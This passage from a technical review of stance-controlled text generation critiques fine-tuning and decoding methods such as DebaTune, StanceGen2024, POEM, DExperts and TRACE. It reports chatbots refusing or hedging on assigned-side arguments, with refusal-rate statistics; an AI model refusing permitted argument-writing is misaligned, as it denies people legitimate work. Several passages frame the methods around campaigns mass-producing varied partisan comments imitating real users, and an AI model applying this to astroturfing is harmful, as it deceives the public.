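3. The first copy answers and revises its statement. The exchange continues for a fixed number of rounds, and the two sides do not have to agree.
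4. The first copy writes a final statement based on the whole debate. This becomes the training text, and the topic, side and one-sentence argument become the instruction.

Li and colleagues collected 710 controversial topics and kept 80 of them for testing. They trained the standard version on 3,780 arguments, three for and three against each of the other 630 topics. The test consisted of 480 requests on topics absent from the training data, which made it harder than the tests of Schiller's model and ArgU, where every topic came from the training data.

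GPT-4 scored control without being told which side the model had been asked to take. It estimated what proportion of each reply supported the topic and what proportion opposed it. A fully controlled reply would be 100% on the requested side. This strict standard suits debate speeches better than ordinary comments, because a reply that begins "Sixty dollars is a lot, but" could lose credit for conceding something, even if that makes it more persuasive.

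GPT-4 assessed quality by comparing each model's replies with DebaTune 7B's on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The quality score is (wins − losses) / comparisons + 1, so it ranges from 0 (always loses) to 2 (always wins), and DebaTune 7B scores 1.

| Model | Control, arguing for | Control, arguing against | Control, overall | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebaTune 7B | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 1.00 |
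| DebaTune 13B | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 1.17 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.910 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.848 | 0.19 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 0.942 | 0.733 | 0.838 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | 0.196 | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.12 |

Of the nine existing models tested, Alpaca controlled stance best but had the worst quality. Li and colleagues found that its replies tended to repeat the assigned argument and add little, which kept them on the correct side. LLaMA 2 Chat had the opposite problem, as it often refused or took a safe middle position, which Li and colleagues attribute to its strict safety training.

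DebaTune did better than Alpaca and Zephyr on both control and quality, so the trade-off that those two models' results suggest is avoidable. However, the test does not measure fluency separately, and a judge that rewards detail may favour long, thorough statements over natural ones.

People also checked 100 replies each from DebaTune 7B and Vicuna 7B, and judged 11 of DebaTune's and 53 of Vicuna's to be bad. These figures exaggerate the failure rates because each sample included every reply that GPT-4 had marked as a failure, plus enough others to make up 100. Based on the control scores, GPT-4 had marked about 15 of DebaTune's 480 replies and 73 of Vicuna's as failures. A separate check of 100 replies that GPT-4 had passed suggests that nearly all the bad replies were among those it had marked as failures. If so, the failure rates were about 2% for DebaTune (11/480) and 11% for Vicuna (53/480),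 and people confirmed about 73% of the failures GPT-4 had marked for each model. GPT-4 was somewhat too strict, but about equally so for both models, so the comparison between them is still valid.

#### What the debate added

Li and colleagues tested whether the debate helped by training other versions on the same topics with fewer or more rounds. The table shows each version's score as an approximate number of successful replies.

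| Training statements | Arguing for (of 240) | Arguing against (of 240) | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 227 | 195 | 0.879 |
| One round | 229 | 228 | 0.952 |
| Two rounds | 230 | 235 | 0.969 |
| Three rounds | 232 | 231 | 0.965 |

Nearly all the improvement was on the "against" side, and one round of debate produced most of it. A likely reason is that ChatGPT's undebated statements against a proposal contained more concessions, and the tuned model learned to make them too. In a debate, the opponent would have attacked those concessions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of revision, because it did not include a version in which ChatGPT revised its statements the same number of times without an opponent.

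Li and colleagues call two rounds optimal, but the results for two and three rounds differ by only two replies out of 480. They seem to have chosen the number of rounds and arguments using the same 80 topics on which they report their main result, which would bias the 0.969 slightly upward.

Eight of the nine existing models, all except LLaMA 2 Chat 7B, were also better at arguing for a proposition than against it. Arguing for a proposition means agreeing with the topic sentence, whatever its politics, so the gap does not show a lean to the left or right. The models may generally tend to agree with a stated proposition, or the topics may propose reforms that few models would readily criticise.

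Li and colleagues further fine-tuned Vicuna 7B on the debate statements alone, and general benchmarks showed little sign that this made the model worse at other tasks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 73.1% to 78.8%, although longer and more detailed answers could account for some of the gain. Its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, from 57.95 to 57.77.

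### What newer models do when asked

All the models in the DebaTune study are old, so LLaMA 2 Chat's reluctance to take a stance is weak evidence about current chatbots. More recent tests use only prompts, and their results indicate how much fine-tuning could still improve.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six chatbots on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Llama 4 Maverick, a later model in the same family as LLaMA 2 Chat, refused 9% of requests, the highest rate of the six. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% and Grok 4 refused almost none.

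A model that agrees to write a text may still not make it one-sided. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, and Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 did so in 31–35%. Many of those responses could fail DebaTune's strict test, but not all of them are failures of control, because some of the requests asked for an analysis or an opinion rather than an argument.

The models also differed in how evenly they treated the two sides. Sonnet 4.5, the grader, rated 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's response pairs as even-handed but only 66% of Llama 4's. A developer that grades its own products with its own model has a conflict of interest, but GPT-5's ratings of even-handedness matched Sonnet's on 92% of the pairs in a subsample.

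Anthropic also describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses, to discourage partisan writing. The training encourages traits such as "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". But Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. The low refusal rates suggest that a model can be trained not to volunteer opinions and still argue an assigned side, which LLaMA 2 Chat usually failed to do.

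A larger and newer test found even fewer refusals. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. Of nearly 74,000 responses, 790 were refusals, or about 1%. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large to 5.45% for GPT-5.4-mini.

The models still refused more requests to argue against something (554) than to argue for it (194), a ratio of 2.86 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini refused about 11% of "against" requests and 5% of "for" requests. The texts that argued against something also scored 0.43 points higher for hedging on a five-point scale.

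The wording of the prompts may explain part of this gap. For healthcare, models had to support or oppose "medical services", and for public transport, "urban mobility". Few people oppose medical services as such, so a model might well give a hesitant or qualified answer. Amayuelas and colleagues did not report how many texts took the requested side, and a low refusal rate gives only an upper limit on that number.

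### Comments on the Harris and Trump campaigns

DebaTune's training texts are polished statements written by a chatbot. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model on comments by real people, which are closer to what a campaign might want to imitate. Their April 2025 paper reports stance control, perplexity and relevance for the same set of systems, so it is the most direct published evidence in this report on how controlling stance relates to fluency.

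The StanceGen2024 dataset covers the period from 21 July 2024, when Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, to 6 November. It contains 837 posts by Harris with about 12,100 comments and 202 posts by Trump with about 12,900. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max) first labelled each comment as for or against the candidate. When the models disagreed, two trained graduate students labelled the comment independently, and a third settled any dispute. Average agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.72.

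This process saves a lot of work, but people did not correct errors that all three models shared. Sarcasm is a likely source of such errors, and the researchers found it common enough to make it one of their categories of comment style. A model trained on mislabelled sarcasm would learn to write hostile comments when asked for supportive ones.

#### The model

Wang and colleagues started from LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open model that accepts images and text, and added a fusion step to combine the two. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the picture and the post's text into separate vectors. An extra learned vector is meant to direct CLIP towards the target, such as the candidate's face. The fusion step then weights the picture's features by how well they match the text and combines them with the text's features.

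As described in the paper, this weighting would give a picture the same weight however well it matched the text. It takes the dot product of one picture vector and one text vector, which is a single score, and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to 1. With only one score, the share is always 1. The actual code may work differently.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the data with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. They credit the results to both fusion and fine-tuning, but they did not test LLaVA fine-tuned on the same comments without fusion, so fine-tuning alone may explain the whole improvement.

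#### The results

A classifier scored stance, GPT-2 Large scored perplexity, and an embedding model scored relevance by comparing generated comments with real ones. A fourth metric used CLIP to compare each comment with the picture, and the tuned model ranked last of the eight on it, at 0.191. That may not matter much, since the researchers observed that the pictures mostly convey the topic and have little effect on stance.

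| System | Input | Control | Perplexity | Relevance | Beaten on both control and perplexity by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Text | 0.838 | 15.4 | 0.537 | None |
| GPT-4 | Text | 0.865 | 26.3 | 0.550 | GPT-4 Vision with both inputs |
| GPT-4 Vision | Image | 0.779 | 21.0 | 0.544 | LLaMA 3 |
| Qwen-VL | Image | 0.576 | 19.3 | 0.546 | LLaMA 3 and Qwen-VL with both inputs |
| GPT-4 Vision | Both | 0.901 | 22.6 | 0.510 | None |
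| Qwen-VL | Both | 0.668 | 17.5 | 0.500 | LLaMA 3 |
| LLaVA, untuned | Both | 0.721 | 198.6 | 0.517 | LLaMA 3 and four others |
| LLaVA, tuned | Both | 0.926 | 58.6 | 0.544 | None |

LLaMA 3, GPT-4 Vision with both inputs, and the tuned model are the only systems that no other system beats on both control and perplexity. Going from LLaMA 3 to GPT-4 Vision raises control by 6.3 percentage points and perplexity by 7.2. Going from GPT-4 Vision to the tuned model raises control by only 2.4 points but multiplies perplexity by 2.6. On a graph, these points would look like a trade-off curve on which each further point of control brings a larger increase in perplexity.

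The three models differ in size, training data and input, so their results don't strictly form a trade-off curve, which would require testing one method at several control strengths. LLaMA 3 may also write blander, more predictable comments than a model trained on social media. Scoring the real comments with GPT-2 Large would have helped to settle this.

Fine-tuning improved LLaVA on every measure except similarity to the picture. Control rose from 0.721 to 0.926, relevance rose from 0.517 to 0.544, and perplexity fell from 198.6 to 58.6. But the untuned model was easy to improve. Its average perplexity was 113 on Harris's posts and 284 on Trump's, which suggests that some of its comments were garbled, since a few extreme values can dominate an average. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by preventing such comments.

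The tuned model's lead over GPT-4 Vision in stance control comes almost entirely from Harris's posts, where it scored 0.940 against 0.894. On Trump's posts it scored 0.911 against 0.909, a difference that could easily be chance with about 2,600 Trump comments in the test set.

A model biased toward hostile comments would also gain the most on Harris's posts. If the test requests had the same mix of stances as the comments, about 87% of those for Harris asked for opposition, and a model that always wrote hostile comments would score 0.87. A model that met every request for opposition would need to succeed on only 55% of the requests for support to reach 0.940. For Trump's posts, where 59% of the comments were hostile, the equivalent figure is 78%. The tuned model may have done much better than these minimums, but the paper does not give separate scores for support and opposition. A test with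 equal numbers of requests for support and opposition would have removed this doubt.

### Are control and quality contradictory?

Wang and colleagues write that stance control and response quality can be "somewhat contradictory", and use this to explain why their model leads in control but not in relevance or perplexity. Their results only partly support this claim.

Tuning LLaVA improved its control, perplexity and relevance together, which is evidence against a trade-off between control and fluency. The researchers also ran GPT-4 Vision and Qwen-VL with the picture alone and then with the picture and the post's text. Adding the text raised GPT-4 Vision's control from 0.779 to 0.901 but worsened its perplexity from 21.0 to 22.6. For Qwen-VL, control rose from 0.576 to 0.668 and perplexity improved from 19.3 to 17.5. Each model's perplexity changed in the same direction for Harris and Trump,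 so the two models probably do differ.

Relevance scores support the remark more strongly. They fell by 0.034 for GPT-4 Vision and by 0.047 for Qwen-VL when the models received the post's text. The scores came from a comparison with mostly hostile real comments, so a model could score lower because it had become better at writing supportive ones. That could explain why relevance fell after the models read the post, which otherwise seems odd. Giving a model more information also differs from pushing it harder towards one side.

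The paper also states that using both text and pictures raised the tuned model's control and its perplexity. The published tables include only the version that uses both, so they contain no comparison to support this claim.

The study has other gaps that limit its conclusions. No human raters judged the generated comments for fluency or relevance. The scores have no error bars, so readers cannot tell how much they would vary between training runs. The study also does not vary control strength, although LoRA would have made this fairly easy. Multiplying the learned correction by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 before adding it to the model would have produced models at increasing control strengths, and their scores would have formed a trade-off curve.

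### Checking the output and varying the arguments

Han, Li and Gao (2025), in *Feedback-Verified Stance-controlled Text Generation Model*, fine-tune open models on stance detection datasets and use a feedback mechanism to verify the stance of the generated text. Their abstract reports a 2.5% improvement in control over several mainstream approaches, with fluency and relevance close to the best. It does not name those approaches or specify whether the 2.5% is in percentage points.

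"Close to the best" implies that the system with the best stance control was not the best in fluency or relevance, though the differences seem to have been small. With StanceGen2024, too, the system with the best control did not lead on every measure. The gain in control would mean less if the classifier that checked the texts, or one trained on similar data, also scored them.

A campaign that needs a thousand comments needs them to make different arguments. *Perspective-driven Preference Optimization with Entropy Maximization for Diverse Argument Generation* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes POEM, a method for training a model to give several different reasons for one stance. The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on sets of human-written arguments, each paired with a claim and a stance.

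In the second stage, the tuned model writes six sets of arguments for each claim and side. Software extracts the main noun phrases and groups them into five themes, or perspectives, such as "better quality" and "permanent copies" for a defence of DVDs. It converts each argument's similarity to the five themes into shares that add up to 1. A set's diversity is the sum of the KL divergences between the shares of every pair of arguments, taken in both directions. With two themes, arguments with shares of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) would score 0.16, and arguments with identical shares would score 0. Training then makes the two most diverse sets more probable relative to the two least diverse.

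The last stage, which runs together with the second, rewards the model for spreading the arguments' internal representations further apart. Cao and colleagues rewarded this spread because directly rewarding unpredictable words could produce meaningless text.

The researchers tested each stage on three collections of claims, starting from Llama 3 8B and from Qwen2.5 7B. These are the results for Qwen on the main collection. GPT-4o-mini rated stance out of 10, and diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the arguments.

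| Version | Stance | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 8.89 | 12.37 | 0.40 |
| With fine-tuning | 9.11 | 11.26 | 0.46 |
| With preference for diverse sets | 9.21 | 11.31 | 0.58 |
| With spread-out representations | 9.36 | 11.67 | 0.70 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the stance score and lowered perplexity by 8–10% in all six combinations of model and collection. The diversity stages together raised the stance score further in all six, but also raised perplexity by 2–5%. Perplexity still stayed below that of the prompted model. The increases were larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which was at most 0.06.

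Removing repetition would be expected to raise perplexity slightly, whether or not the writing gets worse. Human ratings also show little loss of fluency. Two people rated 90 sets of arguments, and the fluency scores for the two POEM models ranged from 9.17 to 9.32 out of 10, compared with 9.24 and 9.31 for GPT-4. The raters did not score the intermediate versions, so it is impossible to tell whether readers would notice any change between the stages.

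After fine-tuning, these small models were not clearly better than a much larger one. On the main collection, Qwen2.5 72B with only a prompt had a stance score of 9.58, compared with 9.36 for the tuned 7B model. On a set of 18 political claims, the tuned model scored higher, 9.83 to 9.64. Matching a model ten times the size would still be useful to someone with limited computing power.

The stance scores deserve some caution because GPT-4o-mini was told which side each set was supposed to take, whereas DebaTune's judge had to infer it. An example from Cao and colleagues shows how this might matter. The claim is that nobody should have to pay child support, and the requested stance is "oppose", so the arguments should defend child support. All four of the tuned Llama model's arguments attack it instead, including "Paying child support is a form of patriarchal oppression". GPT-4 was asked to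 summarise the reasoning behind that argument, and nevertheless wrote that parents have a responsibility to support their children financially.

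## Adjusting word probabilities during writing

Unlike fine-tuning, decoding-time control needs no retraining of the model. In its basic form, it multiplies each next-token probability by a score for the requested attribute:

p′(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × a(x₁, …, xₜ)^α

Here a is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the text will have the attribute if xₜ comes next, and ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the earlier reweighting formula, with control strength α, applied to one token at a time.

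Suppose a reply about the transport levy has reached "I'm voting". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.5 and all other words together 0.2. The scorer gives "yes" 0.9, "no" 0.1 and every other word 0.5. The probability of "yes" rises to 0.64 at α = 1 and to 0.90 at α = 3.

### The cost of scoring an unfinished reply

Most words don't settle the stance of a reply as clearly as "yes" does. The correct score for these words is an average over all possible continuations, which *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls the expected attribute probability. Practical methods can only approximate this average.

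A scorer that rates unfinished text as if it were complete can be badly wrong. Suppose the base model opens 80% of its replies with "Sixty dollars is a lot", and half of those go on to support the levy. The other 20% open with "Vote yes", and all of those support it. The scorer gives the first opening 0.1 and the second 0.95, because the first, on its own, is a complaint about the price.

| Opening | Base model | Correct share among supportive replies | With this scorer, α = 1 | With this scorer, α = 2 |
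|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sixty dollars is a lot" | 80% | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| "Vote yes" | 20% | 33% | 70% | 96% |

Since 60% of the base model's replies support the levy, making all of them supportive requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Even if the software writes the rest of each reply perfectly, the wrong mix of openings adds 0.29 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 2. The correct shares do not change with α, so the scorer's mistake causes all of the extra divergence, and a higher control strength magnifies it. The campaigner also loses the opening that concedes the resident's point.

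FUDGE, one of the methods in the earlier toxicity tests, reduces the problem by training its scorer on the beginnings of labelled texts. The scorer learns to predict how a text with a given beginning will usually turn out, but it learns this from the training texts, not from the model's own continuations.

### PPLM and DExperts

PPLM was an influential early method, which Dathathri and colleagues applied to a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. It adjusts the next-token probabilities indirectly, by changing the activations stored for earlier tokens. At each step, a small classifier uses the activations to estimate the probability that the text has the desired attribute, and PPLM calculates which changes would raise that estimate. It makes three to ten small changes, recomputes the next-token probabilities and draws a token. The size of the changes is the control strength.

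To keep the text fluent, the software penalises KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities and mixes the new probabilities with the original ones before sampling each token. In the sentiment test, people judged 90 texts from each of four versions. Some versions generated several texts, discarded repetitive ones, and kept the one with the best classifier score.

| Version | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency rating (1–5) |
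|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Changed activations | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Changed activations, best of several | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

For sentiment, changing the activations lowered fluency by 0.75 points, a drop that did not show up in perplexity at all. Choosing among ordinary GPT-2 texts gave about the same control with no loss of fluency. For topics such as space or religion, however, choosing raised the success rate only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while changing the activations raised it to 46.9% and lowered fluency from 3.60 to 3.39. GPT-2 rarely writes about a given topic by chance, so a handful of samples may include none on that topic. Choosing among samples probably works as well for stance as for sentiment, provided the model already writes for both sides fairly often.

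PPLM was also slow. Liu and colleagues found that it took 25 seconds to generate a continuation of at most 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds for plain GPT-2 and 0.33 seconds for DExperts.

DExperts gets its score from two further language models. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on several thousand positive film reviews (the expert) and another on negative ones (the anti-expert). The next-token probabilities are then

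p′(x) ∝ p(x) × (p⁺(x) / p⁻(x))^α

where p⁺ comes from the expert and p⁻ from the anti-expert. If the expert gives a word twice the probability that the anti-expert does, its weight doubles at α = 1 and rises about ninefold at α = 3.2. A word that both models find equally likely keeps its original weight. Before applying the formula, the software removes the base model's least likely tokens, so the experts cannot bring back a word that makes no sense in context.

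Much of the method's effect comes from comparing the two models. When the positive expert was used alone, 79.8% of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive, but its perplexity was 64.32 and it tended to turn every subject into a film review. When both experts steered GPT-2 toward positive text, 94.5% of continuations were positive and perplexity was 45.83, compared with 50.0% and 29.28 without control. When they steered it toward negative text, only 3.8% were positive.

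Liu and colleagues also published a trade-off curve for sentiment. They varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts, with negative values steering towards negative text, and found that perplexity rose smoothly as sentiment moved away from neutral. They chose ±3.2 for the main tests because beyond that, further increases in perplexity came with smaller shifts in sentiment.

Readers did not always agree that the text had got worse. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, they preferred DExperts' positive continuations to GPT-2's for both fluency and sentiment. But DExperts continued these prompts positively only 36.4% of the time, so a control strength that works well on neutral prompts can still fail when the prompt favours a negative continuation.

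### Deciding where to push

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the trade-off between control and fluency to adjusting word probabilities at the wrong positions. When they used PPLM to continue "The potato" on a military theme, the output described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon began repeating the word "war". Where PPLM produced "war", GPT-2's own top candidates were words such as "vegetables" and "crops".

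CAT-PAW multiplies the control strength at each position by a factor f. In the simpler version, f is the total probability that the base model gives to a list of attribute keywords, divided by a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1%, control is twice as strong as usual when the keywords have a total probability of 2%, and a tenth as strong when they have a total probability of 0.1%.

Gu and colleagues added this to four existing methods and steered GPT-2 towards positive text. They fitted a line to each trade-off curve. The table shows how much perplexity rises for each gain of ten percentage points in the probability that a classifier gives to "positive". The last two columns show each method's best setting.

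| Method | Cost before | Cost with CAT-PAW | Positive / perplexity before | Positive / perplexity with CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 | 53.1% / 36.2 | 57.5% / 36.5 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 | 55.2% / 53.8 | 60.5% / 53.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 | 64.7% / 59.4 | 64.9% / 57.0 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 | 52.3% / 59.5 | 58.4% / 58.3 |

The loss of fluency more than halved for every method, although DExperts improved little at its best setting. The test used only two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", which the researchers chose because GPT-2 almost never continues them positively. Some strange texts also scored well, including one in which the dog died "in a beautiful, easy-going way that my children will cherish". The sentence is grammatical and full of positive words, but few people would write it.

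Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, decide where to push without a keyword list. They use entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one token and high when it is undecided. In their measurements of a small dialogue model, entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions and 5.0 for adjectives, so there is usually more freedom to choose an adjective. At each step the software calculates the entropy e of the base model's probabilities and of the scorer's, using only the likeliest candidates. It then raises each set of probabilities to the power

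1 + 1 / (1 + e)

with the scorer's power also multiplied by a fixed strength λ. These powers lie between 1 and 2. Because the experiments always picked the likeliest token, only the ratio of the two powers matters, and the effective control strength varies between half of λ and twice λ. It is highest when the base model is undecided and the scorer clearly prefers some candidates.

Shin and colleagues tested control of emotion in replies to everyday conversations. They tuned each method until a grammar classifier scored its text about the same as uncontrolled text, and did not report perplexity. On the small dialogue model (176 million parameters), ECO raised FUDGE's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0%, with grammar scores of 90.30 and 90.34 respectively. It raised the accuracy of another method, Director, from 79.9% to 82.8%. Three human raters also found Director's replies more sensible with ECO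 (3.15 out of 5, up from 2.75).

The benefit nearly disappeared on a larger model. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Director's accuracy on emotion went from 75.43% to 75.66%, a difference of three replies out of 1,286. Simply prompting Llama 2 for the emotion gave 76.28% accuracy, with a slightly lower grammar score (90.10, compared with 90.55 for ECO).

### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* changes the scores themselves to prevent attribute collapse, a rapid loss of fluency once control strength passes a critical level. The paper traces the collapse to scores that favour attribute words too heavily over the ordinary words needed to make a sentence fluent.

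In one example, a model continues "The painting" in a positive tone. An attribute model trained on positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" a probability of 0.03. Another trained on negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Dividing each word's positive probability by the sum of its two probabilities gives "good" a score of 0.91 and "of" a score of 0.375. "The painting good" is then a likely result, although "of" fits much better.

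*Air-Decoding* replaces each attribute model's probability P with −1/ln P before comparing the two models. The scores become 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", which keeps the order but narrows the gap. The example cannot be typical, however, because at the control strength of 140 used in the sentiment experiments, those scores would still favour "good" by a factor of about 10²², too much for any base model's probabilities to offset.

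The formula also weakens control most for words that are unlikely in their position, and this effect may matter more. Suppose a word is twice as likely in positive text as in negative text, which gives it an original score of 0.67. If its two probabilities are 6% and 3%, the new score is 0.55, but if they are 0.06% and 0.03%, it is 0.52. Weaker control on unlikely words would help keep out those that fit the attribute but not the sentence, though the paper leaves the fundamental reason for the method's success to future research.

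One measurement is consistent with that explanation. At high control strength, the researchers compared the 200 most likely tokens after control with the 200 ranked highest by the base model and the 200 ranked highest by the scorer. With reconstruction, about 10% of the tokens were on all three lists, compared with 1% without it.

On sentiment, with GPT-2 Medium as the base model, *Air-Decoding* reached 96.8% accuracy and a perplexity of 26.7. DExperts had 94.7% and 52.0, and GeDi had 94.2% and 169.9. People rated the fluency of the three at 3.96, 3.02 and 2.60 out of 5. Air-Decoding's vocabulary was somewhat less varied than DExperts', which would lower perplexity a little, but given the human ratings, most of the improvement in fluency is probably real.

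### Looking ahead and planning

TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, handles unfinished text directly by estimating how the text will turn out after each possible next token. This estimate requires a sum over possible continuations, which TRACE makes manageable by replacing the large model with a much simpler one for that calculation only.

1. The researchers sample ten million texts from the base model and train a hidden Markov model on them. This model moves between 4,096 hidden states and produces one token from each. They do this once for each base model.
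2. They train a classifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1. The score of a whole text is the product of its tokens' weights.
3. Working backwards from the end of the text, the software computes the average product of all future weights from each hidden state. It stores these averages before writing begins.
4. At each step, it uses them to calculate the expected attribute probability for every candidate token, then multiplies the base model's probabilities by the results.

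The calculation is exact for the simple model but approximate for the large one. It adds about 10% to the writing time, and a classifier for a new attribute takes seconds to train.

In the toxicity test, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 25.4% of prompts without TRACE and 2.6% with it, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. A setting that sharpens TRACE's estimates reduced the share to 1.6% and raised perplexity to 29.83. Weng and colleagues list 12.8% and 32.41 for DExperts, but they copied these figures from the 2021 paper, in which uncontrolled GPT-2 had a toxic share of 52.0%. The toxicity scorer may have changed since then. TRACE's advantage is smaller than the published comparison suggests when each method is measured against its own baseline. DExperts cut the share by 75% and raised perplexity by 27%, while TRACE cut it by 90% and raised perplexity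 by 8%.

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-LDM, a language model that forms a rough plan of its text before writing. It is built from GPT-2 Large, with further training on about 16 billion tokens. After processing the prompt, the model starts with a list of 768 random numbers and refines it in 50 steps into an embedding of the text to come. It then writes token by token, guided by the embedding. A small classifier can control an attribute of the text by adjusting the embedding at each refining step. Because the classifier doesn't change the word probabilities directly, the model can still generate wording that fits the plan.

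Lovelace and colleagues compared STAR-LDM with DExperts at a range of control strengths. For negative sentiment and for reducing toxicity, STAR-LDM had lower perplexity at the same level of control. At its strongest settings, it generated almost no positive text, yet its perplexity was below that of uncontrolled GPT-2 Large. Some of this advantage could come from the additional training rather than planning. A fairer baseline would be GPT-2 Large trained on the same 16 billion tokens and then steered with DExperts. Unlike the other methods here, STAR-LDM cannot simply be attached to an existing model.

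### When a simple table fails

The scorer can be a set of frequency tables instead of a neural network. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) tried to steer the style of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using tables of how often each token appears in a collection of texts, alone or after the previous one or two tokens. The collections were *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts.

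With *Don Quixote*, perplexity under TinyLlama fell from 43.4 to 21.1 at a control weight of 0.1, and the text moved closer to the book's style. This was the only one of the 39 combinations of text collection and non-zero weight that improved style, and since each result rests on 20 prompts, the improvement could be luck. At a weight of 0.8, perplexity exceeded 1,500. Asking TinyLlama to write in the style of Cervantes improved style far more and lowered perplexity to 7.58.

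The failure may come from the formula rather than the idea. As printed, the formula adds the weighted logarithm of each token's frequency to the model's score for that token, but only for tokens that the table lists in the current context. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the formula lowers the scores of words that the style favours and leaves other scores unchanged. This would explain why stronger control made the text less like its source. For news headlines, the share of generated tokens found among the collection's most common ones fell from 83% without control to 45% at a weight of 0.9. The experiment is good evidence that a badly designed adjustment destroys fluency, but weak evidence against word tables in general.

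### From sentiment and toxicity to stance

None of these experiments controlled stance, and some of their examples show that changing sentiment doesn't always change stance. In a small trial of rewriting, Liu and colleagues used the sentiment experts to make sentences more negative. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment", which reverses the stance towards oat milk. But "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" became "I love cats and seeing them play with rotten cereal", which is unpleasant but still expresses a love of cats.

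The same thing happened in ordinary continuations. Given an opening about trust in automation and steered towards negative text, DExperts wrote that automation would fail because its logic was "incoherent and artificial". GeDi wrote about "bad code" and "worse developers". A sentiment classifier could label both continuations negative, but only the DExperts one clearly opposes automation.

A more basic limitation of TRACE's classifier is that it ignores word order, because it multiplies a fixed weight for each token. "Vote for the levy, not against it" and "Vote against the levy, not for it" contain the same words and would get the same score. This matters less for toxicity, where a few words often decide the label. TRACE also raised the average score for political content from 0.17 to 0.51, while perplexity rose from 25.7 to 32.5, but this shows control over a text's topic rather than its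 stance.

CAT-PAW's keyword list has a similar weakness, because supporters and opponents of the levy both write about buses and sixty dollars. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on individual tokens and cannot make decisions "from a global perspective". A supportive reply may need to concede the price in its first sentence and answer that objection in the second. The tests above barely cover such replies, because most of the texts were only 20 to 50 tokens long.

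DExperts looks easier to adapt. One model could learn from comments for the levy and the other from comments against it. Words that both sides use, such as "14" and "council", would largely cancel out in the ratio, leaving the words on which the sides differ. DExperts might not need much data either, since about 650 toxic comments were enough for it to match GeDi at reducing toxicity. But every new target would need its own pair of models, and DExperts would still compute the ratio one token at a time.

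In a conversation, the right stance also depends on the message being answered. A polite reply can still endorse an offensive remark, and a toxicity score that covers only the reply would miss this. The attribute models in *Air-Decoding* suggest a possible remedy. Each is GPT-2 with a prefix, a set of learned vectors placed before the text while the model's own parameters stay fixed. For sentiment, 5,000 film reviews were enough to train one. Researchers could instead train one prefix on supportive replies and another on opposing ones, pairing every reply with the post it answers so that the scores take the post into account.

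Controlling toxicity could also unintentionally shift the stance of replies if the two are linked in the training data. If polite replies agree with the previous message more often than rude ones do, a model that learns to be polite may also learn to agree. Someone who steers a reply about a levy away from rudeness should therefore check that it still takes the requested side.

The general lesson about lost fluency should apply to stance, because the mathematics of scoring unfinished text is the same for any attribute. The published figures for toxicity are unlikely to apply, because stance usually depends on more of the text. Early scores are therefore likely to be less accurate, and the avoidable loss of fluency greater. For a short reply from a model that already argues both sides, best-of-n avoids scoring unfinished text by choosing among complete drafts.

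## Activation steering and prompting

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations. The vector is computed in advance from example texts, so the method does not need to score unfinished text. A prompt also changes the activations, so simply asking for the stance is the baseline for judging steering.

### Making a steering vector

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream.

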